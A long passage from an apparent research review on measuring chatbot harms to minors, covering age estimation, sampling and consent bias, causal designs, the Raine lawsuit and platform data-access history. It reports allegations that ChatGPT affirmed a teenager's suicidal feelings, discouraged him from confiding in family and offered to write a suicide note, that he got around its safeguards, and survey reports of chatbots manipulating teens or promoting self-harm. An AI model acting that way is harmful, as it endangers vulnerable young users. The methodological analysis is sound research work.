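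The failure to block is harder to excuse. The researchers instructed a Gemini model to end the chat once it was confident that a user was under 13, and it did so in 59 of 60 tests where the child disclosed her age. But they invented all the messages and tested the five products without logging in, so OpenAI's predictor had no account history to use. The audit therefore can't show how many real children a company fails to recognize.

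Many young children talk to chatbots instead of typing, and estimating age from speech introduces other errors. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of under-13s to three AI models, which classified the speaker as over 13 in anywhere from 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. One model estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties because other software had encoded the audio twice. A company that tests only the model could miss a fault like this.

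### Who drops out along the way?

Even if every age is recorded correctly, researchers see a teenager's chats only if she has a suitable device, uses the chatbot, gets permission, agrees to take part and still has the chats. If 70% of those who reach each of these five steps get past it, only about 17% of teenagers remain.

Studies can miss many minors because of the devices they use. Nearly 99% of the minors in the Aura keystroke study used Apple devices, according to Maheux and colleagues. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of app activity logs, recruited 13- to 17-year-olds from an online panel and accepted only iPhone users. Its reported attrition of under 10% counts participants who became inactive after joining, but not those who ignored the invitation.

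Teenagers who choose companion chatbots may also differ from their classmates before they start using them. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15, found that chatbots with a relational style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Its own sample was unusual too, as 90% of the adolescents had tried ChatGPT, whereas Pew found that 59% of a somewhat older group used it. The questions differed, but families who join online research panels may well be keener on technology than most.

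A minor who has permission must still hand over the chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked Character.AI users for their chat histories and found that people with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were the heaviest users. People who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate. Donated logs could therefore exaggerate distress and under-represent intense use. Teenagers who need a parent's permission may behave differently.

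Some of the 237 donors' words may also be missing, because the export tool let them remove sensitive passages before donating. Teenagers can also delete conversations before exporting their data or, on a monitored phone, switch off the monitoring keyboard.

### What does parental permission do to a sample?

Researchers usually seek either active parental consent, where a minor can take part only if a parent agrees, or passive consent, where the minor can take part unless a parent objects. A letter that a parent never sees therefore counts as a refusal under active consent and as agreement under passive consent. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite a meta-analysis of school mental health screening in which 55 to 58% of students took part under active consent and 90 to 96% under passive consent.

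The two methods also produce different samples. Liu, Cox and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors*, combined 15 studies with a total of 104,074 children. Samples recruited with active consent were younger, with more girls, fewer African Americans and less reported substance use. The test statistics show that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance but not how large they are, so researchers can't use them to correct a study of chats.

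Cha and colleagues cite this meta-analysis for the claim that the highest-risk young people are the least likely to be represented. That is a stronger claim than a lower average rate of substance use, and the Dutch evidence is less clear-cut. Koning and van der Rijst had already surveyed 691 students under passive consent when a school switched to active consent, so they could see who was missing afterwards. Only 50.9% took part with consent in the next survey. The missing students drank more and reported less strict rules about alcohol at home. They were also older and more often girls, whereas Liu and colleagues found that active consent brought in more girls.

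When the researchers considered these factors together, age, sex and rules about alcohol predicted who was missing, and they concluded that the missing group was not especially at risk. A survey of the remaining half would still have underestimated drinking unless the researchers adjusted for differences such as age.

The losses may be worse for studies of private chats, which often touch on subjects that families find harder to discuss than alcohol. *Parents’ views of psychological research with children* cites a study related to adolescent sexuality in which only 30 to 40% of parents consented. In a depression screening programme described in *Observational research with adolescents*, requiring active parental permission disproportionately excluded high-risk students. Teenagers may also exclude themselves. *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*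 acknowledges that teenagers hiding suicidal thoughts from their parents may not have joined because they needed a parent's permission.

### How a true rate of 20% becomes 13%

Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers (20%) have risky chats. When researchers invite all 1,000 to a study, 30% of those 200 join, along with 50% of the other 800. The study gets 60 teenagers with risky chats and 400 without, so it reports a rate of 13% (60 of 460).

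Weighting can correct this if the researchers have measured the reason some teenagers stayed away. In this example, suppose the reason is distrust of their parents. Only 20% of teenagers who distrust their parents join, compared with 60% of the others. Within each group, teenagers with risky chats are as likely to join as those without.

| | Distrust their parents | Trust their parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
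| All teenagers | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Teenagers with risky chats | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Join the study | 70 | 390 | 460 |
| Join and have risky chats | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Each participant stands for | 5 teenagers | 1.67 teenagers | |
| Weighted number with risky chats | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The weighted result is 200 out of 1,000, which matches the true 20%. To get it, the researchers had to ask participants about trust and learn from another source that 350 of the 1,000 distrust their parents.

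Now suppose that having risky chats makes teenagers less likely to join, and that the researchers know only participants' ages. Half of the 1,000 teenagers are under 16, and 100 in each half have risky chats. In each half, 30 of those 100 join, along with 200 others, so the rate among participants is again 13%. Weighting the two halves differently doesn't change that figure, although the true rate is 20%. Data described as "weighted to match the population" may therefore still have this bias.

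### Are Aura's figures too low?

Maheux and colleagues argue that their study probably understates risky chatbot use, partly because minors can switch off the keyboard. The participants' parents also pay for monitoring, so these minors may be better supervised than most.

But some parents may have bought the app because they were already worried. The researchers warn against comparing age groups directly for a similar reason, since younger children who are prone to risk-taking "may elicit greater monitoring." The same could be true at any age, which would make the figures too high for minors in general.

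An invented example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Of 1,000 minors who use chatbots, 100 have risky chats. Worried parents monitor 20 of those 100, while other parents monitor 90 of the remaining 900. Of the 110 monitored minors, 20 have risky chats, or 18%, although the true rate is 10%. If half of those 20 switch off the keyboard, the study records risky chats for 10 of the 100 minors still monitored, which matches the true rate by chance. If fewer switch it off, the estimate is too high.

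The switched-off keyboard is a convincing reason to think the study misses some risky chats on the phones it covers, but it doesn't show that the rate among all young chatbot users is higher than the study found. The researchers have no demographic information beyond age, so they can't weight the results for income or family circumstances. Aura could ask parents at registration why they want monitoring, and compare the children of worried parents with the rest. Its earlier study measured app use separately from typing, so the company may also be able to look for days when a child spent an hour in a companion app but the keyboard recorded nothing.

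### Which way does each source err?

The table gives the likely error in estimates of the share of minors who use chatbots and have risky chats. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the true share.

| Source | Who or what is missing or mislabelled | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs, by stated age | Minors who claimed to be adults | Probably too low, since minors who want adult content have a strong reason to lie |
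| Company logs, by predicted age | Minors who resemble adults, and adults who resemble minors | Unknown, because the topic of a chat may affect the label |
| Aura's keystrokes | Unmonitored families, and chats typed with the keyboard off | Unknown, because the two main errors may point in opposite directions |
| Logs donated by minors | Minors without permission, unwilling donors, deleted chats | Unknown; distressed users may hide their chats or be keener to share them |
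| School software | Chats at home and at night | Too low |
| WildChat | Every user's age | No estimate for minors is possible |
| Court filings | Nearly all uneventful conversations | Far too high if treated as a sample |

### What would make the samples better?

A probability sample starts from a list that covers nearly all teenagers or households and gives each a known chance of being invited. Many will still refuse, but researchers can count the refusals, which they can't do when they advertise for volunteers online.

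They can then calculate the range of possible answers. In the example above, 460 of the 1,000 teenagers took part and 60 of those had risky chats. The true rate could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 540 had risky chats, to 60%, if all of them did. That range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows how much depends on the missing teenagers. Researchers can narrow it with an openly stated assumption. If the missing teenagers are at least as likely as participants to have risky chats, and at most three times as likely, the rate is between 13% and 27%.

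It also helps to give participants a questionnaire before asking for their logs. *The Rise of AI Companions* linked survey answers to donated chats, so it could compare donors with people who answered the questions but didn't share their chats. It then used a Heckman selection model, which estimates who donates together with the outcome being studied, and allows for unmeasured traits that affect both. The method is most reliable when it includes a variable that affects people's willingness to donate but not the outcome. The study relied on demographic details and patterns of chatbot use, which could easily affect well-being too.

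Researchers could test this better by offering some teenagers, chosen at random, $20 for their existing logs and the rest $5, if an ethics board agreed. Because the logs already exist, the payment can't affect what the teenagers typed. If the $20 group donates more often and its logs contain more risky chats, the teenagers who donate only for the higher payment probably have more risky chats than those who would donate for $5. The test would still miss teenagers who turn down $20 and minors whose parents refused at the start.

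A company could check its age labels by inviting a random sample of users to verify their ages and comparing the results with its predictions. It should calculate the error rates separately for accounts with and without risky chats, because one overall accuracy figure would hide the problem described above. The comparison would still leave out users who refuse to verify their ages.

Comparing sources is most informative when they have different weaknesses. Aura's keystroke data and donated logs both depend on parents' cooperation, so researchers would learn little from agreement between them about teenagers whose parents would refuse. A chatbot company could provide a better check, without releasing any conversations, by publishing what share of its teenage users' chats takes place at each hour of the day. If a tenth of those chats take place after midnight but hardly any of the donated ones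 do, researchers would know that late-night conversations are underrepresented in the donated logs.

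## Can anyone show that a chatbot caused the harm?

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl starts confiding in a companion chatbot in March and scores much worse on a depression questionnaire in June. The chatbot may have made her worse, perhaps by agreeing with every bleak thing she wrote. Or she may have started using it because she was already getting worse in February. Both could be true if she returned to the chatbot whenever she had a bad week and using it made the next week worse. Or her parents may have separated that spring, which could explain both the chats and the score.

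Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing who gets a chatbot now and who waits three months. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including their parents' marriages.

| Explanation | What happens over time | Effect of a randomly chosen delay |
|---|---|---|
| Distress leads teenagers to chatbots | Distress rises before use | None on distress |
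| Chatbots worsen distress | Use rises before distress | Those who wait feel better |
| Both | Each rises after the other | Those who wait feel better |
| Something else causes both | They rise together, or in either order | None on distress |

### What teenagers report

Most of the evidence comes from one-time surveys of teenagers. In the Florida Atlantic University survey of 3,466 teenagers mentioned earlier, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked about 13 kinds of harmful experience with chatbots, and 47.1% of users reported at least one. According to *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026), 32.3% of users said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 18.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal. Between 13% and 15% reported messages promoting self-harm or suicide.

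Florida Atlantic University describes the 47.1% in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. If it is a share of users, as Gallagher also describes it, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed reported a harm. In the total, an awkward question about someone's address also counts the same as encouragement to commit suicide.

The self-harm figure would be alarming even if the true rate were several times lower. But the survey recorded what teenagers remembered, not what the chatbot wrote, and a few careless answers can greatly distort the figure for a rare experience. If 100 of the about 2,090 chatbot users in the sample had ticked every box as a joke, they would have added almost five percentage points to every figure, including more than half of the 9% who said a chatbot was biased. Boys and 13-year-olds reported many of the harms more often, but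 they may either experience more of them or answer surveys differently. Hinduja and Patchin found it counterintuitive that heterosexual teenagers reported more harm, since earlier research had found greater online risks for LGBTQ+ youth.

Another survey found much more positive experiences. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, questioned a national sample of people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026), 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and 91.7% of those found it helpful. The two surveys are compatible, because a teenager can find one reply comforting and another creepy. Finding advice helpful also doesn't mean that it worked. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*,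 warn that a chatbot that feels helpful could delay a young person in seeking other help.

### How well do people know their own use?

Surveys that link chatbot use to distress usually rely on people's own estimates of that use. Research on social media use suggests that such estimates are inaccurate. Kollins (2025), in *Technology Effects and Child Health*, cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies that found a correlation of only 0.35 between the use people reported and the use their devices recorded. Squaring that correlation shows that reported use accounts for only about 12% of the variation in recorded use.

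Errors like these can hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and distress is 0.20. If the errors in people's estimates are unrelated to distress, the correlation in a survey would be about 0.07 (0.20 × 0.35). A researcher would need about 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting that, compared with about 200 with device records.

The errors can also make chatbot use and distress look related when they aren't. If unhappy teenagers feel guilty about their chatbot use and overestimate it, reported use will rise with distress even when actual use does not. A larger sample would make the false result look more certain.

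### Which came first?

Questioning the same people repeatedly can help researchers tell whether distress or dependence on AI comes first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues, includes only one such study of adolescents, which followed young people in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. That favours the view that distress comes first. However, a questionnaire about dependence doesn't record what a chatbot wrote, so the finding doesn't rule out harm from particular replies.

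Studies of adults show that the answer can depend on the questionnaire. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, greater social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence only that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

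*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. Earlier use had a tiny effect through this route, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that would be less than half a point.

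The order of events is also less clear than suggested by the paper's subtitle, "Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction". Zhang and colleagues measured continued use, time with other people and final well-being in the same follow-up survey. A user who became depressed between the two surveys might have stopped seeing friends and turned to Character.AI as a result. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted some of their models for this, but no adjustment can show what happened to those people.

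Even a clear order of events would not prove cause. A girl might start using a chatbot in March and become depressed in June because her parents separated. Statisticians can partly account for lasting differences between people by comparing each person with herself at other times. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes an attempt to do this with three rounds of surveys, but the model did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable solution. A simpler model linked perceived support from chatbots directly to less loneliness, but also to more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

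### The TECHWISE study

Aura, the company behind the keystroke study, has started TECHWISE, a study that deals with several of these problems. According to Kollins, who works for Aura, it will recruit up to 1,000 Americans aged 8 to 17 and record their app use and keystrokes. Participants will complete questionnaires on mental health and loneliness at the start and after one, two and three months, and will rate their mood, stress and sleep every day. Parents will give consent and children assent, which the keystroke study did not seek. A family can earn $300.

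Because the ratings are daily, researchers can compare a boy's mood after a night of heavy chatbot use with his mood after a night of light use. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same about him, such as his family's income. A quarrel at dinner could still cause both the heavy use and the low mood the next morning, so the researchers would also need to measure his mood before he opened the app.

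The study is also limited because Aura's keystroke data doesn't include the chatbot's replies, three months is short, and the protocol is about phones and social media in general. Recruitment was slow at first, and 106 families provided data in the first six months. Kollins expected the first findings in spring 2026. Aura has since drawn on TECHWISE for a "Digital Wellbeing Index", which scores young people's phone habits from 0 to 100. The index doesn't show how chatbots affect children, though it may interest parents. The plan to share the data with qualified outside researchers is more promising, since they could study that question themselves.

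### Which experiments are ethical with minors?

No ethics board should let researchers give 14-year-olds a chatbot they suspect will cause dependence in order to see whether it does. But researchers can compare the current version of a chatbot with one they hope is safer, or ask randomly chosen users to take a two-week break. They can also study a short conversation about an ordinary problem, with a clinician available. A company that can't give a new safeguard to everyone at once could randomly choose which accounts get it first.

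*I am here for you*, the study of chatbot style mentioned earlier, used an even milder method. The adolescents read two short conversations, in random order, instead of talking to a chatbot themselves. Both conversations were about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings. The adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the warmer chatbot at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the other.

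Since everyone read both versions, the difference is good evidence that the style of a chatbot's replies affects how close young people feel to it. The study also found that this style appealed especially to vulnerable adolescents, but that is weaker evidence of cause because the researchers didn't randomly assign stress or poor relationships. The experiment also can't show whether feeling close to a chatbot is harmful after months of use.

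OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a much more extensive trial with adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

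The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely than those who used text. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant effect of any assigned condition. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the trial did not assign the extra time, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it.

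The trial is still a useful model for linking chats to outcomes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label the trial's 31,857 conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar things, then compared the labels with each participant's questionnaires. In a parallel study of ordinary ChatGPT users, OpenAI linked 4,076 survey responses to users' accounts. Software labelled these users' voice conversations without anyone reading them. A study of teenagers could work the same way with parental permission and the teenagers' assent, but it would need a way to alert a clinician if the software found a message about suicide.

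Such trials can detect changes in loneliness, but suicide attempts are much harder to study. Suppose 2 in 1,000 teenagers a year need hospital treatment after an attempt. If a safer chatbot design halved that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the design prevented only a tenth of the cases, they would need about 740,000 in each group. Only a large chatbot company could run a trial of that size, and it would need hospital records to count the attempts. Zuromski and colleagues found no research that followed young people to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

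### What the Raine case can establish

Courts can obtain months of one person's conversations with a chatbot, including both sides, which most researchers lack. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the Raine family's filings show that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. Over the following months it became his confidant, remembered intimate details and affirmed his feelings. The family claims that it discouraged him from talking to them and kept the conversation going as the warning signs grew clearer. According to Zuromski and colleagues, it also offered to write a suicide note for him.

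In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It also said the family's excerpts lacked context and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

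Both sides' numbers could be right. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so some replies may appear in both counts. A reader would need to know what ChatGPT wrote each time. The six-to-one ratio does not show that any reply helped Adam plan his death, but if one did, a hundred referrals would not excuse it.

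The full log could settle narrower questions, such as whether Adam or ChatGPT first brought up a particular method. If ChatGPT supplied details that he later used, that would be strong evidence that it affected how he died, but weaker evidence that he would otherwise have lived. A civil court can still reach a verdict, because it only has to decide what is more likely than not in one case.

With consent, researchers could collect such logs from young people treated in hospital after a suicide attempt, and compare the week before each attempt with an earlier week in the same person's log. If dangerous replies were more common just before attempts, even in response to similar messages, the evidence that the chatbot caused harm would be much stronger. The study could include young people who died only if their families agreed to share the logs.

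### When Character.AI closed its chats to minors

In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18. Researchers could not have assigned thousands of teenagers to lose a companion they were attached to, but the company did something close to it. Users who had just turned 18 kept their access, while those a few months younger lost it. A researcher could use this difference, as the following invented example shows.

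| Average well-being score | October 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 17, who lost access | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Users aged 18, who kept it | 52 | 53 | +1 |

The 18-year-olds' one-point improvement might be due to the end of exams or the holidays. If the 17-year-olds would have improved by the same amount without the restriction, the restriction accounts for their other two points. That assumption is more plausible for two groups in the same school year than for 13-year-olds and adults.

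*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described lost sleep, falling grades, strained relationships, and returning to the app after trying to quit. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so the sample can't show how common these problems are. The posts date from before the restriction, but they suggest that some users would miss the chatbot badly at first. An evaluation should therefore measure well-being after a week as well as after several months.

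It would need the following data:

- **Each user's real age.** A 16-year-old who claimed to be 20 may have kept her access. Researchers should still count her with the minors, because those who got around the restriction may be the most attached.
- **The date each account lost access, and how much its owner had used it before.** Someone who opened the app twice is unlikely to feel much difference.
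- **Use of other chatbots afterwards.** If most teenagers moved to PolyBuzz or ChatGPT, an unchanged well-being score would say little about the effect of giving up companion chatbots.
- **Well-being, sleep and school attendance from before November 2025.** Researchers can't collect these now, and teenagers' memories of how they felt a year ago are a poor substitute.

Character.AI had records of use but not of well-being, and its bankruptcy has made the future of those records uncertain. TECHWISE might have both kinds of record for a few teenagers. If 1,000 participants joined at an even rate over a year that included the restriction, about 250 would have been in the study on any given day. Pew found that 9% of teenagers use Character.AI, so perhaps 22 of those 250 would have lost access, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Aura's much larger collection of keystrokes could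 at least show where Character.AI's young users went next, if Aura kept recording after September 2025.

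## What happened when researchers sought social media data?

Social media researchers struggled to get data from companies long before chatbots became popular. They have used data that companies chose to share, collected their own, and recently asked regulators to order companies to release more.

### Social Science One and the missing users

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. Facebook tightened access to its data, but it also agreed to a new kind of research partnership, Social Science One, founded by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the results.

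The Charles Koch Foundation's *Scholars Access to 38 million URL Social Media Dataset* (2020) reports that the full dataset did not arrive until February 2020. Facebook attributed the delay to the difficulty of protecting users' privacy. According to King and Persily, the dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, including what types of people had viewed and shared each link.

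Facebook had added random noise to the counts, as OpenAI now does in Signals. Noise barely affects large counts but can obscure small ones. If it typically shifts a count by 50 clicks, a researcher can still rely on a figure of 100,000 clicks but learns almost nothing from a figure of 20. Noise therefore most limits research on rare events, which includes most research on serious harm.

Facebook also left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares. News links are more likely than most to be shared publicly, so this made news, including false news, look up to four times as common as it was. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports that from 2017 to 2021, the number of links in the dataset rose and fell in nearly the same way in 46 very different countries. The paper attributes this largely to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered how many links reached the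 threshold. A researcher could easily have mistaken these swings for changes in what people cared about.

The worst flaw came to light in September 2021, when The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the American figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those whose activity revealed their political leanings. Researchers had been publishing studies based on the data for two years. Facebook called it a technical error, and there is no good evidence that it was deliberate. Nobody could have found the flaw by studying the dataset alone. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed it when he compared the data with a separate report that Facebook had just published.

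### What the 2020 election studies made possible

Facebook's next big partnership let outsiders help design experiments. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 other researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Facebook (2020) promised to ask participants for explicit consent, record the study plans in advance, and let Professor Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin observe the work and comment on it publicly. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, did not pay the academics.

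The partnership let researchers run experiments that outsiders would have struggled to run alone. In one experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, they removed political ads from some people's feeds for six weeks before the election. In another, they replaced algorithmically ranked feeds with chronological ones and compared people's political attitudes about three months later. Research on chatbots mostly lacks randomized comparisons like these.

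Wagner praised the results but not the arrangement. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he stands by his description of the studies as "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical" and his conclusion that the academics had "independence by permission". In Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, he says they stayed independent by declining to become temporary Meta employees, which meant they could not use the raw data. Meta's staff analyzed that data for them, and Meta also influenced which questions the team asked. Under such an arrangement, academics can be free to publish whatever they find and still not learn of more revealing questions that the company's data could have answered.

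The first four papers came out in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as further evidence that the main features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. Some of the academics disagreed with his interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Changing one person's feed for three months can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, or what effects years of use had already had.

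### The feed that changed during the experiment

A dispute over one of those papers shows how much outsiders depend on a company to explain its product. The study of the time-ordered feed ran from late September to late December 2020 and found that the feed showed Facebook users more content from untrustworthy sources than the standard algorithm did. But around the election, Meta made emergency changes to that algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In 2024 a team led by Chhandak Bagchi at the University of Massachusetts Amherst counted 63 of these changes and argued in *Science* that they had made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

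To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose untrustworthy news makes up 10% of what the normal algorithm shows, 6% of what the emergency version shows and 8% of a time-ordered feed. Comparing the time-ordered feed with the emergency version would suggest that the algorithm reduces people's exposure to untrustworthy news, while comparing it with the normal version would suggest that the algorithm increases it.

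The original researchers replied that they had warned their results might not apply at other times, and that Meta had publicly announced some of the emergency measures. Both points are fair, but readers needed to know how the changes affected the group that kept the normal feed, and Meta was best placed to tell them. The same problem could arise in a chatbot trial if the company quietly tightened its safeguards halfway through.

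Munger objects more broadly in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* He considers the project the peak of this kind of research, but argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the studies. He argues that governments should instead make companies measure and disclose their own effects. This would produce answers faster, but someone would still have to check the companies' results.

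### The Instagram well-being pilot

In 2024, Meta also offered data for research on teenagers through a pilot programme with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes more transparent research. The non-profit's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being* invited academics to study the social and emotional health of teenagers and young adults, with room for about five to seven projects. An academic board chose the projects, and the non-profit said Meta would take no part except to respond to requests for data.

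Researchers could get up to six months of Instagram data, according to Engadget's *Meta gives researchers access to Instagram data for teen mental health study*. CASD, a French organization that hosts sensitive data, provides the secure system they work on and lets them export only results that protect participants' privacy. Minors needed a parent's permission to take part.

Meta had less control over this pilot than over the election studies because it didn't choose the researchers or the questions, but it did decide which data to offer. Media Street reported that the data might include how long a teenager used Instagram and how many accounts she followed, but not her posts, comments or messages. A study could link heavy use to low mood, but it couldn't show what she had seen or what anyone had written to her. A chatbot pilot with the same exclusions would leave out the whole conversation.

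### When companies take access away

New York University's Ad Observatory collected its data from volunteers rather than from Facebook. The volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they had seen each one. The researchers could then look for ads missing from the company's public archive. In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut off their access to its other research tools.

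Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that a 2019 privacy order from the FTC required it to act. After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook had reason to worry about academics who collected data through volunteers. But the people who had not agreed were mainly advertisers, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not bar it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

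CrowdTangle was a free tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram drew the most reactions. Facebook bought it in 2016, and Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Meta said the tool gave an incomplete picture because a post that attracts many comments may not reach many people. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts. Adding them was a good reason to build a new tool, but it didn't justify closing CrowdTangle before everyone who relied on it could switch. Most journalists at commercial news organizations did not qualify for the Content Library.

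Twitter, now X, let academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free until it ended free access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). One of the paid plans that followed cost $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, for a million posts a month, a tenth of the earlier free limit.

X never showed that its prices reflected the cost of serving researchers. A fee that covered that cost would be easy to defend, since supplying data costs money and X was losing a lot of it. Its confidentiality argument was even weaker. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X was selling equivalent data to anyone who could pay, so the data could hardly have been too sensitive for approved researchers.

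Researchers who collect posts without permission risk a lawsuit. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which ran the ChatGPT persona tests, over research that relied partly on automated copying of posts. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A small university team might have given up long before the ruling.

### What Meta's own studies found about teenagers

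Some of the best-known evidence about minors on social media comes from research that Meta never meant to publish. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents, including one that reported that "teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression", according to Net Influencer's *Meta and COS Open Request for Proposals*. Another slide summarized a finding as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

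Meta replied that the one-in-three figure referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all teenage girls. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than made it worse. Meta was right about which girls the figure covered, and its own slide had caused the confusion. But the survey recorded what girls believed about Instagram, so it could not establish whether Instagram had harmed or helped them.

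Lawsuits made more of this research public. In a 2021 internal survey, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous seven days. Outsiders rarely have figures for such a specific age group and period. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 project called Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs, who included American school districts, accused Meta of hiding evidence that its product caused harm. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed.

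People in a study like this know they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. This is a real weakness, and Mercury was not specifically about minors, but Meta could have published the results and explained the flaw. Boutopoulou reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth billions of dollars, subject to court approval, in litigation over harm to young users.

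### Did Meta suppress research on children?

In September 2025, several current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual reality products. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children. The whistleblowers said that lawyers had screened and sometimes vetoed sensitive research, and that managers had discouraged staff from recording that children under 13 were using the headsets. In one interview in Germany, a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the recording and written records of the remark deleted.

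Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues for its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also pointed to privacy laws that require companies to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

COPPA is one such law, but a company can delete a child's personal details and still record that a child under 10 reportedly received sexual messages. The number of approved studies doesn't disprove the allegation either, because it doesn't show which studies Meta rejected or what the lawyers changed. Without the complete files, outsiders can't tell how common the conduct was.

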